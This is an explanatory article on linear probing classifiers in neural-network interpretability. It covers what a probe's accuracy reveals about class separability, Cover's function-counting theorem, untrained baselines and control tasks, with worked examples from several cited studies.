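# What a linear probe's accuracy shows about class separability and about what a network learned

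## What is a linear probe, and which labels can it be trained on?

A linear probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on the internal values of a neural network to find out what information about the input those values contain. Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced the method under that name, for image classifiers, in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, counts probing classifiers among the most widely used tools in the field, and *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) calls the linear probe "the field's default instrument".

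The main result of a probing experiment is usually the probe's accuracy, which is the share of examples it classifies correctly. Researchers disagree about what this accuracy means. Some argue that it depends on whether the labels used to train the probe were the correct answers or the network's own answers.

### Layers, activations and the probe

A neural network computes its answer in stages called layers. Each layer receives a list of numbers, combines them in weighted sums, usually applies a fixed nonlinear function to each sum (often setting negative values to zero), and passes the new list to the next layer. The list that a layer produces for one input is the activation at that layer. In an image classifier, the first layer receives the pixel values and the last layer produces one score per class. The class with the highest score is the network's answer. Training adjusts the weights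 until the answers are mostly right. A frozen network is one whose weights no longer change, so a researcher can run images through it and record activations without altering it.

Write *h* for the activation at the layer under study. A linear probe consists of a matrix *W*, with one row of weights per class, and a vector *b*, with one number per class. Multiplying *h* by *W* and adding *b* gives one score per class, and the probe's answer is the class with the highest score:

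probe's answer = argmax(*Wh* + *b*)

The ten-class readout in *Learning cortical representations through perturbed and adversarial dreaming* (2021) is a small example. It maps 256 activation values to ten scores, so its matrix has 10 rows and 256 columns, or 2,560 adjustable weights (this version leaves out *b*). The last layer of an ordinary image classifier has the same form, so fitting a probe amounts to attaching a new last layer to an earlier stage of the network and skipping the layers in between.

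The word "linear" refers to the shape of the boundary between classes. The points where two classes have equal scores form a hyperplane, the counterpart of a straight line in many dimensions. A probe can tell cats from dogs perfectly if some hyperplane has all the cat activations on one side and all the dog activations on the other. No choice of *W* and *b* can do this if the dog activations form a shell around the cat activations, even though the two groups never overlap. In the strict sense, two classes are linearly separable if a linear boundary puts every example of each class on its own side. Real activations seldom meet this condition, and papers often describe degrees of separability instead. For example, *Greedy Layerwise Learning Can Scale to ImageNet* (2018) defines the linear separability of a layer as the highest accuracy that any linear classifier can reach on it.

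To train the probe, the researcher first uses the softmax function to turn its ten scores into ten probabilities that add up to one. The cross-entropy loss for a training example is the negative logarithm of the probability that the probe gave to that example's label. The loss is about 0.1 if that probability is 0.9, and about 4.6 if it is 0.01. An optimiser then adjusts *W* and *b* to lower the average loss. Alain and Bengio point out that this problem is convex, so the optimiser cannot get stuck in a solution that is better than those nearby but not the best overall.

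The score has to come from held-out examples, which are not used to fit the probe, because a probe with enough weights can memorise its training set. Alain and Bengio warned that an overfitted probe would give meaningless measurements. The first few layers of Inception v3, one of the image classifiers they studied, produce a few million values per image, so they kept a random 1,000 of these values for each probe.

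Freezing the network also saves computation. Because the activations never change, a researcher can compute them once, save them, and fit as many probes as needed. On one pretrained network, Alain and Bengio could process about 100 images per second by running the network and about 6,000 per second by reading saved activations from disk. The same activations can be used with any set of labels, because the label enters the procedure only in the loss, where it selects one of the ten probabilities. Running the same code with different labels produces a different probe.

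### What the probe was for

Alain and Bengio compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. Like a thermometer, a probe should not disturb what it measures, so they blocked every training signal from the probe back into the model. They proposed using probes to characterise a network's layers, follow the progress of training, and diagnose models that train badly. They trained their probes to predict the classes that the network was learning to recognise, but noted that other sets of labels would work as well.

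The idea has a slightly longer history in language research. In *Probing Classifiers* (2021), Belinkov names two 2015 studies, by Köhn and by Gupta and colleagues, as perhaps the first of this kind. Both trained classifiers on word embeddings, the fixed vectors that represent words, to predict grammatical and semantic properties. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) mentions probes later used to compare the quality of image encoders, recover the board state from a network that plays Othello, and find a representation of falsehood in language models.

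Belinkov also describes the set-up formally, which makes the choice of labels explicit. An original model, trained on an original dataset, maps an input *x* to an answer. A probe maps the activation at some layer to a property *z*, using a second dataset that pairs inputs with values of *z*. The probe's performance depends on both models and both datasets. In a study of grammar, *z* might be a word's part of speech, which the original model was never trained to predict. For an image classifier, there are two obvious choices of *z*, which are easy to confuse because they usually have the same value.

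### Two labels for every image

If a network classifies 10,000 unseen images into ten classes with 90% accuracy, each image has two labels. The true label is the correct class according to the dataset, and the model prediction is the class the network gave. The two labels are identical for 9,000 images and differ for the other 1,000, which form the disagreement set. For example, a cat that the network classified as a dog has the true label "cat" and the model prediction "dog".

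A researcher can train a linear probe on a network's activations to predict either the correct class or the network's own answer, including its mistakes. The first is a true-label probe and the second is a prediction probe. The researcher can score each probe against both labels, which gives four scores. Accuracy is the share of held-out images on which a classifier gives the true label, and agreement is the share on which a probe gives the same class as the network.

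| | Compared with the true label | Compared with the network's answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Probe trained on true labels** | accuracy of the true-label probe | agreement of the true-label probe |
| **Probe trained on model predictions** | accuracy of the prediction probe | agreement of the prediction probe |

For any one probe, accuracy and agreement can differ only because of the disagreement set, since on the other 9,000 images giving the true label and agreeing with the network are the same event. Suppose that a probe gives the shared label on 8,800 of those 9,000. On the remaining 1,000 it gives the true label 150 times, the network's wrong answer 600 times, and some third class 250 times. Its accuracy is (8,800 + 150) / 10,000, or 89.5%, and its agreement is (8,800 + 600) / 10,000, or 94%. In general

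accuracy − agreement = *t* − *m*

where *t* is the share of all images on which the network is wrong and the probe gives the true label, and *m* is the share on which the probe repeats the network's mistake. Neither can exceed the network's error rate, so for this classifier the two scores of one probe are never more than ten percentage points apart. The better the network, the less room there is for a difference.

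Two kinds of label give a probe the same supervision when they agree on every example used to fit it. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) examines a case of this in language models, where an experimenter prescribes which answer the model should give. On some trials the prescribed answer is always the true one, so a probe fitted to those trials gets the same labels whether they mark the truth or the prescribed answer. If the model also makes no errors, its own answers match both. The paper calls this complete agreement "perfect aliasing" and concludes that such data cannot determine what the resulting probe tracks. Similarly, if the image classifier makes almost no errors on its training images, and the researcher fits both probes on those images, the two sets of labels will be nearly identical, and so will the probes.

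When a model makes many errors, a probe trained to predict the model's answers can behave differently from one trained to predict the correct answers. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, trained both kinds on the same activations. They gave Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, three-digit additions such as 327 + 471 and recorded its activations at the equals sign, just before the answer. The probes predicted the first digit of the sum, a ten-class problem much like the image classifier's. The dataset held 800 additions, half answered correctly and half incorrectly, so the two labels differed on half of the examples. The researchers used 70% for training and 30% for evaluation, and fitted a separate probe at each of the model's 26 layers. One experiment used the first digit of the model's answer as the label. The next changed only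 the label, to the first digit of the correct sum.

Sun and colleagues report both results as "accuracy", although the figure for the first experiment is what the table above lists as agreement. Their "linear probe" has a single output, which they round to the nearest digit. It can succeed only if the digits lie in numerical order along one direction, and it did poorly at every layer. The form argmax(*Wh* + *b*), which has a separate row of weights for each digit, did far better. They call it multi-class logistic regression.

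### The argument about the two probes

The argument at issue has two parts, one for each probe.

According to part one, a true-label probe measures how well a linear boundary separates the classes, whatever the network does with that separation. *W* and *b* depend only on the activations and the correct labels. The readout, the part of the network after the probed layer, affects neither the fit nor the score. A researcher could scramble the readout until the network answered at random, and the true-label probe at the earlier layer would have exactly the same accuracy as before. On this view, a high score describes how the activations are arranged, not how the network answers. Alain and Bengio similarly wrote that probes "only measure the level of linear separability" of the features at a layer.

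Other papers infer more from the same score. *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data* (2023) takes a probe's success at separating examples of a concept from unrelated examples as evidence that the model has learned the concept. *Understanding Probe Behaviors through Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2023) treats the probe's accuracy on test data as an indication of how much knowledge the model retains. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) treats linear decodability as the standard testable criterion for whether a model has encoded a feature. "Learned", "retains" and "has encoded" are different claims, and Belinkov complains that the literature often uses such words without defining them.

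True labels raise another concern, because they teach the probe itself to do the task. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) asked whether a grammar probe's high accuracy means that the representation encodes linguistic structure or that the probe has just learned the task.

In the second part of the argument, the prediction probe is the remedy. Its labels include the network's mistakes. If the network classified a cat as a dog, the probe is trained to answer "dog", and to the extent that it learns these labels, it makes the same mistakes. According to the argument, a prediction probe therefore cannot be more accurate than the network, which limits it to 90% for the ten-class classifier. The strong form of the claim rests on this limit. If the probe can never be more accurate than the network, then none of its accuracy comes from learning the task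 on its own, so its accuracy reflects what the network learned.

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) trained probes to reproduce a language model's final output from its earlier layers. The target was the full set of probabilities the model gives to possible next words, which carries more detail than the single top answer. According to the paper, probes trained on this target "are not incentivized to learn extra information" beyond what the model has learned. It cites Hewitt and Liang on the problems that true labels can cause.

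That sentence describes what the training loss rewards, which is matching the network and never correcting it. It doesn't limit a finished prediction probe's accuracy on held-out examples, and the claim that such a limit exists should not be attributed to Belrose and colleagues. Suppose that a prediction probe on the ten-class classifier reached 91% accuracy, measured over so many images that chance could not explain the extra point. The strong form, which sets a limit on accuracy, would be false, but the weak form, which is only about what the loss rewards, would still hold, because a probe can pick up something that its training never rewarded.

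## What does a probe's accuracy on true labels say about separability?

According to the first part of the argument, a true-label probe measures how well a linear boundary separates the classes. "The classes" could mean the examples a researcher collected or every example the network might receive. The difference is large in practice, because when each activation has thousands of values, a linear boundary can separate a small collection under almost any labelling.

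### Separable samples and separable distributions

Two classes in a finite sample are strictly linearly separable if a hyperplane can be placed with each class entirely on its own side. *Sparsity-Probe* (Ben-Shaul and Dekel, 2021) defines two sets as linearly separable if their convex hulls do not intersect. In the plane, the convex hull of a set of points is the region inside a rubber band stretched around them.

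A distribution specifies how often each combination of activation and true label occurs, including for inputs nobody has collected. *A*(*W*, *b*) is the probability that a probe with weights *W* and bias *b* gives the true label to an example drawn from this distribution, and *A*\* is the highest value any probe can reach. The classes are linearly separable in the distribution if some probe reaches *A* = 1.

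If the distribution is separable, so is every sample from it. But a separable sample can come from a distribution that isn't separable, because any two examples with different activations form a separable sample, whatever their labels.

### Cover's count of separable labellings

In 1965 Thomas Cover published a formula for how many labellings of a set of points are separable. There are 2^*N* ways to give each of *N* points one of two labels. Let *d* be the number of values in an activation, let *D* = *d* + 1, and let C(*n*, *k*) be the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. If the points are in general position, the number of separable labellings is

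S(*N*, *D*) = 2 × [C(*N*−1, 0) + C(*N*−1, 1) + … + C(*N*−1, *D*−1)]

Points in the plane are in general position if no three lie on the same line. In three dimensions, no four can lie on the same plane, and in d dimensions, no d + 1 can lie on the same hyperplane.

The extra dimension in *D* comes from the probe's bias *b*, which has the same effect as appending the constant 1 to every activation. Without a bias, every boundary has to pass through the origin. *On the probability of linear separability through intrinsic volumes* (2024) notes that moving all the points by the same amount can affect separability only if the probe has no bias.

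Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives the formula by adding points one at a time. Suppose that *N* points have a separable labelling and a new point arrives. If some separating hyperplane passes through the new point, a tiny shift puts the point on either side, so the old labelling produces two new ones. If no separating hyperplane passes through it, the old labelling produces only one. Forcing a hyperplane through a given point removes one degree of freedom, so S(*N*, *D*−1) of the old labellings produce two. This gives the rule

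S(*N*+1, *D*) = S(*N*, *D*) + S(*N*, *D*−1)

and applying it repeatedly gives Cover's formula.

For example, take the four corners of a square, with *d* = 2 and *D* = 3. Three of the corners have 2 × (1 + 2 + 1) = 8 separable labellings, which is all of them. When the fourth corner is added, the number of these labellings that extend to two separable labellings each is S(3, 2) = 2 × (1 + 2) = 6, and the other two extend to one each. The total is 14, which matches the formula applied directly to four points, 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14.

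Four points have 16 labellings, so two are missing. These are the XOR labellings, which give one label to one pair of opposite corners and the other label to the other pair. They are named after the "exclusive or" function, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The convex hull of each class is a diagonal of the square, and the diagonals cross, so no line separates the classes.

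If *N* is at most *D*, the sum in Cover's formula includes every term from C(*N*−1, 0) to C(*N*−1, *N*−1), which add up to 2^(*N*−1). So S(*N*, *D*) = 2^*N*, and every labelling is separable. When *N* = 2*D*, exactly half of the labellings are separable. In high dimensions, this share falls abruptly around *N* = 2*D*. *Brains and pseudorandom generators* (2013) proves that a random labelling is almost never separable once the number of points exceeds twice the dimension by any fixed percentage. *McCulloch-Pitts brains and pseudorandom functions* (2016) states that a random labelling is almost always separable when the number of points is below twice the dimension by any fixed percentage.

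### Why a perfect training score can be trivial

In one experiment on LLaMA-2-13B, a language model from Meta, researchers trained probes to tell true statements about cities from false ones. They trained on 2,400 of their 3,000 statements. Each activation had 5,120 values, so *D* = 5,121. If the 2,400 activations are in general position, a linear probe can fit all 2^2,400 possible labellings, so it could score 100% on its training set even if the researchers had labelled the statements at random.

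Most labellings would stop being separable only with about four times as many statements. By Orhan's approximation to Cover's formula, about 99% of labellings are separable for 10,000 points in this space, but only about 0.6% are for 10,500 points.

A perfect fit to 2,400 statements also doesn't determine how the next one will be classified. By the argument in Orhan's proof, a separating hyperplane can pass through the new activation whenever *N* is smaller than *D*. One hyperplane that fits the training set perfectly would therefore classify the new statement as true, and another as false. Häberle and Bölcskei (2026), in *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures*, call this ambiguous generalisation.

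They also explain why Cover's count can be too high for real data. Data often lie close to a structure with far fewer dimensions than the space around it, and then the points are usually not in general position. If the points, with the constant 1 appended, span only *r* dimensions, at most S(*N*, *r*) labellings are separable. For example, if the 2,400 LLaMA activations spanned 500 dimensions, almost no random labelling of them would be separable, because 2,400 is far more than twice 500, so a perfect training score would be a real finding. This bound depends on how many directions the points span, which can be far more than the dimension of the structure they lie near. A one-dimensional curve can bend through hundreds of directions, and Häberle and Bölcskei show that sets spread across more directions have more separable labellings.

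In *RAPTOR*, Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested separability directly on language-model activations. They used six collections of human-written text, each with two classes, such as sarcastic and sincere headlines, and 28 layers for each collection, giving 168 training sets. On each set they fitted a linear support vector machine, which looks for the hyperplane with the widest gap between the classes, at three settings that heavily penalise training errors. It reached zero training errors on 152 of the 168 sets (90.5%). A perceptron, an older and simpler method for finding a hyperplane, did so on 144 sets.

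Some of the fits gave convergence warnings, so Gao and colleagues call the test a diagnostic and not a certificate. A fit with zero errors has found a separating hyperplane, so the doubt is mostly about fits with a few errors, which may have stopped before finding one.

The table below compares these counts with the held-out accuracy of the tuned linear probes in the same paper. The accuracy ranges cover six language models, each probed at its best layer, so the two columns do not describe exactly the same networks.

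| Dataset | Layers with a separable training set, out of 28 | Held-out accuracy at the best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | 26 | 98.8–99.9% |
| STSA (sentiment) | 26 | 93.2–94.8% |
| Sarcasm | 28 | 89.6–96.5% |
| CounterFact (factual statements) | 22 | 80.0–90.9% |
| HateXplain (hate speech) | 26 | 74.1–79.0% |
| Common | 24 | 71.6–74.6% |

Separability of the training set is a poor guide to how well a linear boundary divides the classes in general. Cities and HateXplain are separable at the same number of layers, but their held-out accuracies differ by at least 19 points. CounterFact is separable at the fewest layers, yet its held-out accuracy is higher than HateXplain's.

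### What held-out accuracy adds

Held-out accuracy estimates *A*(*W*, *b*) for the one hyperplane that training produced. No hyperplane can do better than *A*\*, so

*A*(*W*, *b*) ≤ *A*\*

A linear probe's held-out accuracy is, up to sampling error, a lower bound on the accuracy of the best linear classifier for the same layer, labels and data distribution.

If a probe correctly classifies a share *a* of *n* independent held-out examples, the standard error of its accuracy is √(*a*(1 − *a*)/*n*). For a score of 95% on 10,000 images, the standard error is about 0.2 percentage points, so the best linear classifier almost certainly reaches at least 94%. For the same score on the 600 statements in the LLaMA test set, it is 0.9 points.

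This calculation assumes that the held-out examples are independent of the training examples. In the LLaMA experiment, some probes scored below 50% on held-out statements, which is worse than guessing, probably because of how the data was split. Small balanced datasets lower held-out accuracy because a label that is overrepresented in training is underrepresented in testing. Suppose a dataset has five true and five false statements about India. If four of the true ones and two of the false ones land in the training set, a probe can learn that statements about India tend to be true, but three of the four left for testing are false.

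Something similar may have happened with CounterFact in the *RAPTOR* benchmark. When Gao and colleagues kept all statements about the same subject in the same part of the split, their probes' average accuracy at the best layer rose from about 84.3% to 85.8%, but they did not test why.

Reporting only the best of many probes usually overstates how separable the classes are, because the highest of many noisy scores tends to be too high. Gao and colleagues avoided this by choosing the best layer on one set of examples and measuring its accuracy on another.

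### Why 95% does not mean separable

A probe can score high even when no hyperplane can separate the classes. Suppose the activations of cats and dogs form two bell-shaped clouds of equal spread, with centres 3.3 standard deviations apart. The best boundary lies halfway between the centres and classifies 95% of images correctly. The other 5% fall on the wrong side however much data the researcher collects, because the clouds overlap. But if the researcher draws only 2,400 images from these clouds in 5,120 dimensions, some hyperplane will separate that sample perfectly, giving a training accuracy of 100% even though *A*\* is 95%.

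With ten classes, average accuracy also doesn't show which classes the errors are in. If the classes are equally common, a probe with 95% accuracy may classify eight of them perfectly and get a quarter of the cats and a quarter of the dogs wrong. Even a perfect held-out score doesn't prove that the true error rate is zero. A probe with a true error rate of 0.5% has about a 5% chance of making no mistakes on 600 examples.

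The result also depends on the labels. Ben-Shaul and Dekel point out that the same activations can form clusters by class under one set of labels and be completely mixed under another. A claim that a layer is 95% separable is therefore incomplete without the classes and data used to measure it.

### Why a low score does not prove inseparability

A probe's accuracy on true labels is a lower bound on the best linear classifier's accuracy, and it can be far below it. A probe may score 70% even if the best linear classifier would reach 95%, and this can happen for several reasons.

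Too little training data can lower a probe's held-out accuracy. With few examples per dimension, many hyperplanes fit the training set, and most of them do badly on new examples. Gao and colleagues used a simplified mathematical model in which held-out accuracy depends on the number of training examples divided by the number of dimensions. They then trained probes on subsets of real data of six different sizes. Across 12 combinations of model, dataset and layer, the ordering of the accuracies matched the theory fairly closely, with a median rank correlation of 0.86. This figure is somewhat inflated because they picked the regularisation strength that gave the highest correlation in each case.

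Regularisation, a penalty on large weights, also affects a probe's accuracy. Gao and colleagues compared a linear probe whose penalty they tuned on validation data with one whose penalty they fixed in advance. Tuning raised accuracy by an average of 3.5 points across all layers, models and datasets. On HateXplain, with the 32-billion-parameter language model Qwen 2.5, it raised best-layer accuracy from 68.3% to 75.9%. Both probes were linear and used the same activations and labels, so the lower score could not have been the limit of linear separability.

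The optimiser can also be the problem. The loss is convex, but it has no minimum when the training set is separable and the weights are not penalised. Scaling up the weights of a separating hyperplane keeps lowering the loss towards zero, so the weights grow until the optimiser stops. Adding a penalty on the weights gives a finite solution.

More data and better optimisation may still not close the gap, because the probe is trained to minimise cross-entropy rather than to maximise accuracy. The XOR labelling is an extreme case. If the four corners of the square are equally common, a line that cuts off one corner classifies three of the four correctly, so *A*\* is 75%. But cross-entropy is lowest when all the weights are zero and the probe gives each class a probability of 50%, so the fully trained probe does no better than chance.

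### Information that a linear probe cannot find

XOR also shows that a layer can contain complete information about a class without the classes being linearly separable. Suppose an activation consists of two values, *x* and *y*, each either 0 or 1, and an image belongs to class B when exactly one of them is 1. Together, *x* and *y* determine the class, but no linear probe classifies more than 75% of the images correctly if the four combinations are equally common.

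One extra unit in the next layer can fix this. The unit computes *u* = max(0, *x* + *y* − 1), which is 1 only when both values are 1. Then *x* + *y* − 2*u* equals 1 for every image in class B and 0 for all the others, so a linear probe on *x*, *y* and *u* can classify every image correctly. A low score at one layer therefore does not mean the rest of the network lacks the information it needs to answer correctly.

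Ben-Shaul and Dekel illustrate the same limit with three artificial two-dimensional datasets, including two interlocking spirals and concentric circles. In each, a smooth curve separates the classes completely, but a linear probe fails. They conclude that researchers should also measure nonlinear separation, and propose a method based on decision trees. A more flexible probe would detect more of the information, but its accuracy would no longer measure linear separability.

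### How separability changes with depth

Classification networks rearrange information roughly as the XOR example does, and probes can show this layer by layer. Alain and Bengio reported the first such results with linear probes in 2016. Montavon and colleagues had done a related analysis in 2011, transforming each layer's features with a nonlinear method before fitting a linear classifier.

Alain and Bengio probed ResNet-50, an image classifier that consists mainly of 16 blocks of layers. Other researchers had already trained it on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Each layer's output is made up of feature maps called channels. To keep the probes small, Alain and Bengio pooled the values in each channel into one number. They then trained a true-label probe after every block. The table shows their reported error rates converted to accuracy on validation images.

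| Blocks | Values given to each probe | Accuracy after the first and last of these blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 256 | 6% → 12% |
| 4–7 | 512 | 13% → 24% |
| 8–13 | 1,024 | 23% → 49% |
| 14–16 | 2,048 | 59% → 69% |

A probe on the input image scored 1%. Accuracy rose after every block except the eighth, where it fell by one point.

Deeper probes also received more values, which alone could have raised their accuracy. The table suggests that this is not the main cause. Accuracy more than doubled between blocks 8 and 13, although the number of values stayed at 1,024. The only drop in accuracy, a small one, came when the number of values rose from 512 to 1,024. The results for Inception v3 support this, since every probe received 1,000 randomly chosen values and accuracy still rose gradually with depth.

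Later layers cannot contain more information about the true label than earlier ones, because each layer computes its activation only from what came before. Alain and Bengio express this with the data processing inequality, a theorem which states that processing a signal never adds information about its source. If *Y* depends on *X*, and *Z* depends only on *Y*, then

*I*(*X*; *Z*) ≤ *I*(*X*; *Y*)

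where *I* is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. What increases with depth is how easily a linear classifier can use the information. The training loss rewards this directly only at the last layer, and Alain and Bengio describe the separability of earlier layers as a by-product. Comparing the curve with an untrained baseline would show how much of it is due to training.

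Probe accuracy does not necessarily increase with depth. Alain and Bengio also built a 128-layer network to classify handwritten digits, with a connection that let the signal bypass the first half. The network learned the task, but the probes showed that no useful signal was passing through the bypassed layers.

Doimo's later measurements in *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) agree with the original curve. He probed ResNet152, a deeper version of ResNet-50, and a Vision Transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. He trained the probes on five sixths of a set of 90,000 ImageNet images from 300 classes and measured their accuracy on the rest. In both networks, accuracy rose almost linearly with depth.

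Doimo then kept the same activations and replaced the 300 classes with two, animals and objects. In ResNet152, accuracy on the two broad classes stopped rising around layer 124, while accuracy on the 300 classes peaked only after layer 151. In the Vision Transformer, the corresponding points were around blocks 11 and 18. The depth at which classes become separable therefore depends on the classes chosen.

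He also ran a clustering algorithm, which groups nearby activations without using labels. Its groups began to match the classes only late in ResNet152, around the layers where probe accuracy peaked. Probe accuracy had already risen steadily through more than a hundred earlier layers, where the groups did not match the classes. A hyperplane fitted with labels can divide a cloud of activations that has no visible gaps, so classes can become more separable without forming separate clusters.

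The rise in probe accuracy towards the output may also be specific to networks trained to classify. Doimo examined iGPT, a model that learned to generate images without class labels, and found that images of the same class were close neighbours in the middle of the network. Doimo compared nearest neighbours, so the result does not show where a linear probe would be most accurate.

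## Does separability show that the network learned the classes, or that it uses them?

"The network learned the classes" can mean that training made the classes easier to separate, or that the network relies on the separation when it answers. A true-label probe's accuracy establishes neither. The classes may already be partly separable in the raw inputs or in a network with random weights, so a researcher has to compare the trained network with an untrained baseline to see whether training made them easier to separate. The network's readout also may not use a separation that a probe finds easily, so testing whether the network relies on it requires changing the network or its input and checking whether the answers change.

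### Baselines on raw inputs and untrained networks

The simplest comparison is to train the same probe on the raw inputs, which for an image classifier are the pixel values. Alain and Bengio's probe scored 1% on the pixels and 69% after the last block of ResNet-50, so nearly all of the separation arose inside the network. But this comparison doesn't show how much of it came from the trained weights and how much from the architecture itself.

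An untrained baseline shows whether training made the classes more separable. The researcher builds the same architecture, leaves the weights at their random starting values, records activations at the same layer and trains the same probe on them. A probe on a random layer can be more accurate than one on the raw inputs, because a wide layer of random units often contains some whose nonlinear transformations help separate the classes, as the extra unit did in the XOR example.

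Suppose a probe scores 40% on the pixels, 55% on an untrained network and 95% on the trained one. Training then accounts for only 40 points of the final score, because the probe reaches the other 55 without any training of the network.

Zhang and Bowman (2018) found in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* that an untrained baseline can be surprisingly high. They studied LSTMs, networks that read a sentence one word at a time and update an activation at each word. Some of the LSTMs had learned to translate or to predict the next word, and others had random weights between −0.1 and 0.1. A probe used each activation to predict the word's part of speech (45 possible tags) or its CCG supertag, one of 1,327 labels that describe how a word combines with the words around it. The probes had a hidden layer of 1,000 units, so they were not linear.

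Zhang and Bowman also calculated the score for giving each word the tag it had most often in the training set. This requires no network, so it serves as a raw-input baseline. The table compares this score with those of the first layer of an untrained LSTM and the first layer of the language model they trained on the most text, about 63 million sentences.

| | All of the probe's training data | 10% of it | 1% of it |
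|---|---|---|---|
| **Part of speech:** most frequent tag | 89.9% | 88.6% | 81.8% |
| Untrained LSTM | 93.7% | 90.5% | 74.5% |
| Trained language model | 96.7% | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| **CCG supertag:** most frequent tag | 71.6% | 68.3% | 62.3% |
| Untrained LSTM | 85.4% | 77.0% | 60.9% |
| Trained language model | 93.0% | 90.1% | 83.9% |

Training the network seems to add only 3 points to part-of-speech accuracy when the probe gets all its training data, but 20 points when it gets 1%, although the networks are the same. Zhang and Bowman explain that an untrained LSTM preserves the identity of nearby words, and a large probe with many examples can memorise which combinations of words go with which tags. To check this, they trained probes to name the neighbouring words, and the untrained LSTMs did better than every trained one. So the gap between a trained and an untrained network depends partly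 on how much data the probe gets, and a comparison at only one training size can be misleading.

The gap was much larger for the linear probes in *Calibrated concept profiles*. Its author, Piotr Wilam, studied OpenCoder-1.5B, a language model for code, at several points in training. For each of 164 Python constructs, such as the *for* loop, a probe had to distinguish prompts that used the construct from prompts in which the same word appeared in another role, for instance inside a string or a comment. Guessing would score 50%. The probes read the residual stream, the running vector to which each layer adds its output.

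| Text seen in training | Median probe accuracy | Median margin |
|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 65.3% | 3.2 |
| 4.19 billion tokens | 99.8% | 13.8 |
| 83.9 billion tokens | 99.9% | 16.5 |
| 2,034 billion tokens | 99.9% | 14.8 |

Training created most of this separation within the first 1,000 steps. At each of the three trained checkpoints, between 145 and 148 of the 164 constructs had at least 99% accuracy, so accuracy could no longer rank the constructs or the checkpoints. But the margin, the distance of held-out prompts from the probe's boundary, kept changing.

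The untrained score also depends on where the probe is attached. Wilam tested 31 of the constructs on the hidden units inside the model's layers, where the untrained median was 80.2% instead of 65.3%. A probe's accuracy therefore needs to be compared with an untrained baseline from the same part of the network.

### Control tasks and selectivity

An untrained baseline uses the same labels with an untrained network. In their control tasks, Hewitt and Liang instead kept the trained network and replaced the labels, to find out how much a probe can learn by itself.

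To build the control task for parts of speech, they assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 tags at random, drawn with the same frequencies as the real tags. Each word kept its tag in every sentence. If "love" was assigned the adverb tag, it counted as an adverb whether it was used as a noun or a verb. They then trained the same kind of probe on the same activations to predict these random tags, and measured its accuracy on held-out sentences. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

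Random tags have nothing to do with grammar, so to predict them a probe has to recognise the word from its activation and remember its tag. This works on new sentences only because words recur. If each occurrence had its own random tag, a probe might still fit its training set, as Cover's count explains, but it could only guess on held-out sentences. Wilam ran this sort of control by shuffling the labels, and the probes scored 50%. Shuffling can expose a mistake in the data split, but it doesn't measure how well a probe memorises.

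Hewitt and Liang tested probes on the first layer of ELMo, a language model built from LSTMs:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, squeezed through 10 dimensions | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All four probes are about equally good at predicting the real tags. But adding 1,000 hidden units to the linear probe improved its accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags and by 21.6 points on the random ones, so the extra units mostly helped it memorise. Even without them, the linear probe learned 71.2% of the random tags.

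A harder task was to find each word's grammatical parent, the word it depends on. The control task gave each word a random rule, such as always attaching to the first word of the sentence. A probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the control task, for a selectivity of −0.7. A bilinear probe, the closest counterpart of a linear one for pairs of words, was more selective (6.6) but less accurate (89.0%). Hewitt and Liang concluded that the bilinear probe could not extract some information about sentence structure, and that a less selective probe can sometimes be the better choice.

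They also used selectivity to compare layers. One of their networks kept ELMo's trained word vectors but passed them through an LSTM with random weights, so it had learned nothing about how words combine. The table gives the results for linear probes, and its middle column can be calculated from the other two.

| Activations | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained word vectors, untrained LSTM | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |
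| ELMo, first layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

A probe is barely more accurate on ELMo's second layer than on the untrained LSTM, so accuracy alone shows little effect of training. But the random tags show that individual words are harder to identify from the second layer. Hewitt and Liang argued that the probe's accuracy there must therefore come from something that the trained layers computed. This is plausible, though the control task only shows that word identity is less accessible, not what the probe used instead.

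The same table shows that a probe can be highly selective even when the layer under study is untrained. A probe on the network with the untrained LSTM had a selectivity of 20.6, far above the 4.5 that a more flexible probe got on ELMo itself. Barez and colleagues treat high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the property, and low selectivity as leaving the matter open. A selective probe may be reading information that is in the representation, but that information can come from the word vectors rather than the layer under study.

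Control tasks also rest on the assumption that only the probe can be responsible for success on random labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this assumption. Its method gives the language model the probing task as a prompt instead of attaching a separate classifier. It scored about 94.3% on parts of speech and 74.5% on the control task, and by that measure it was the least selective method in the comparison, although another test in the paper had pointed to the opposite conclusion. The paper traces the contradiction to the activations, which can contain the information needed for the control task, such as word identity. If one layer preserves word identity and another discards it, the same probe will have different selectivity on the two, even if the parts of speech are equally separable in both.

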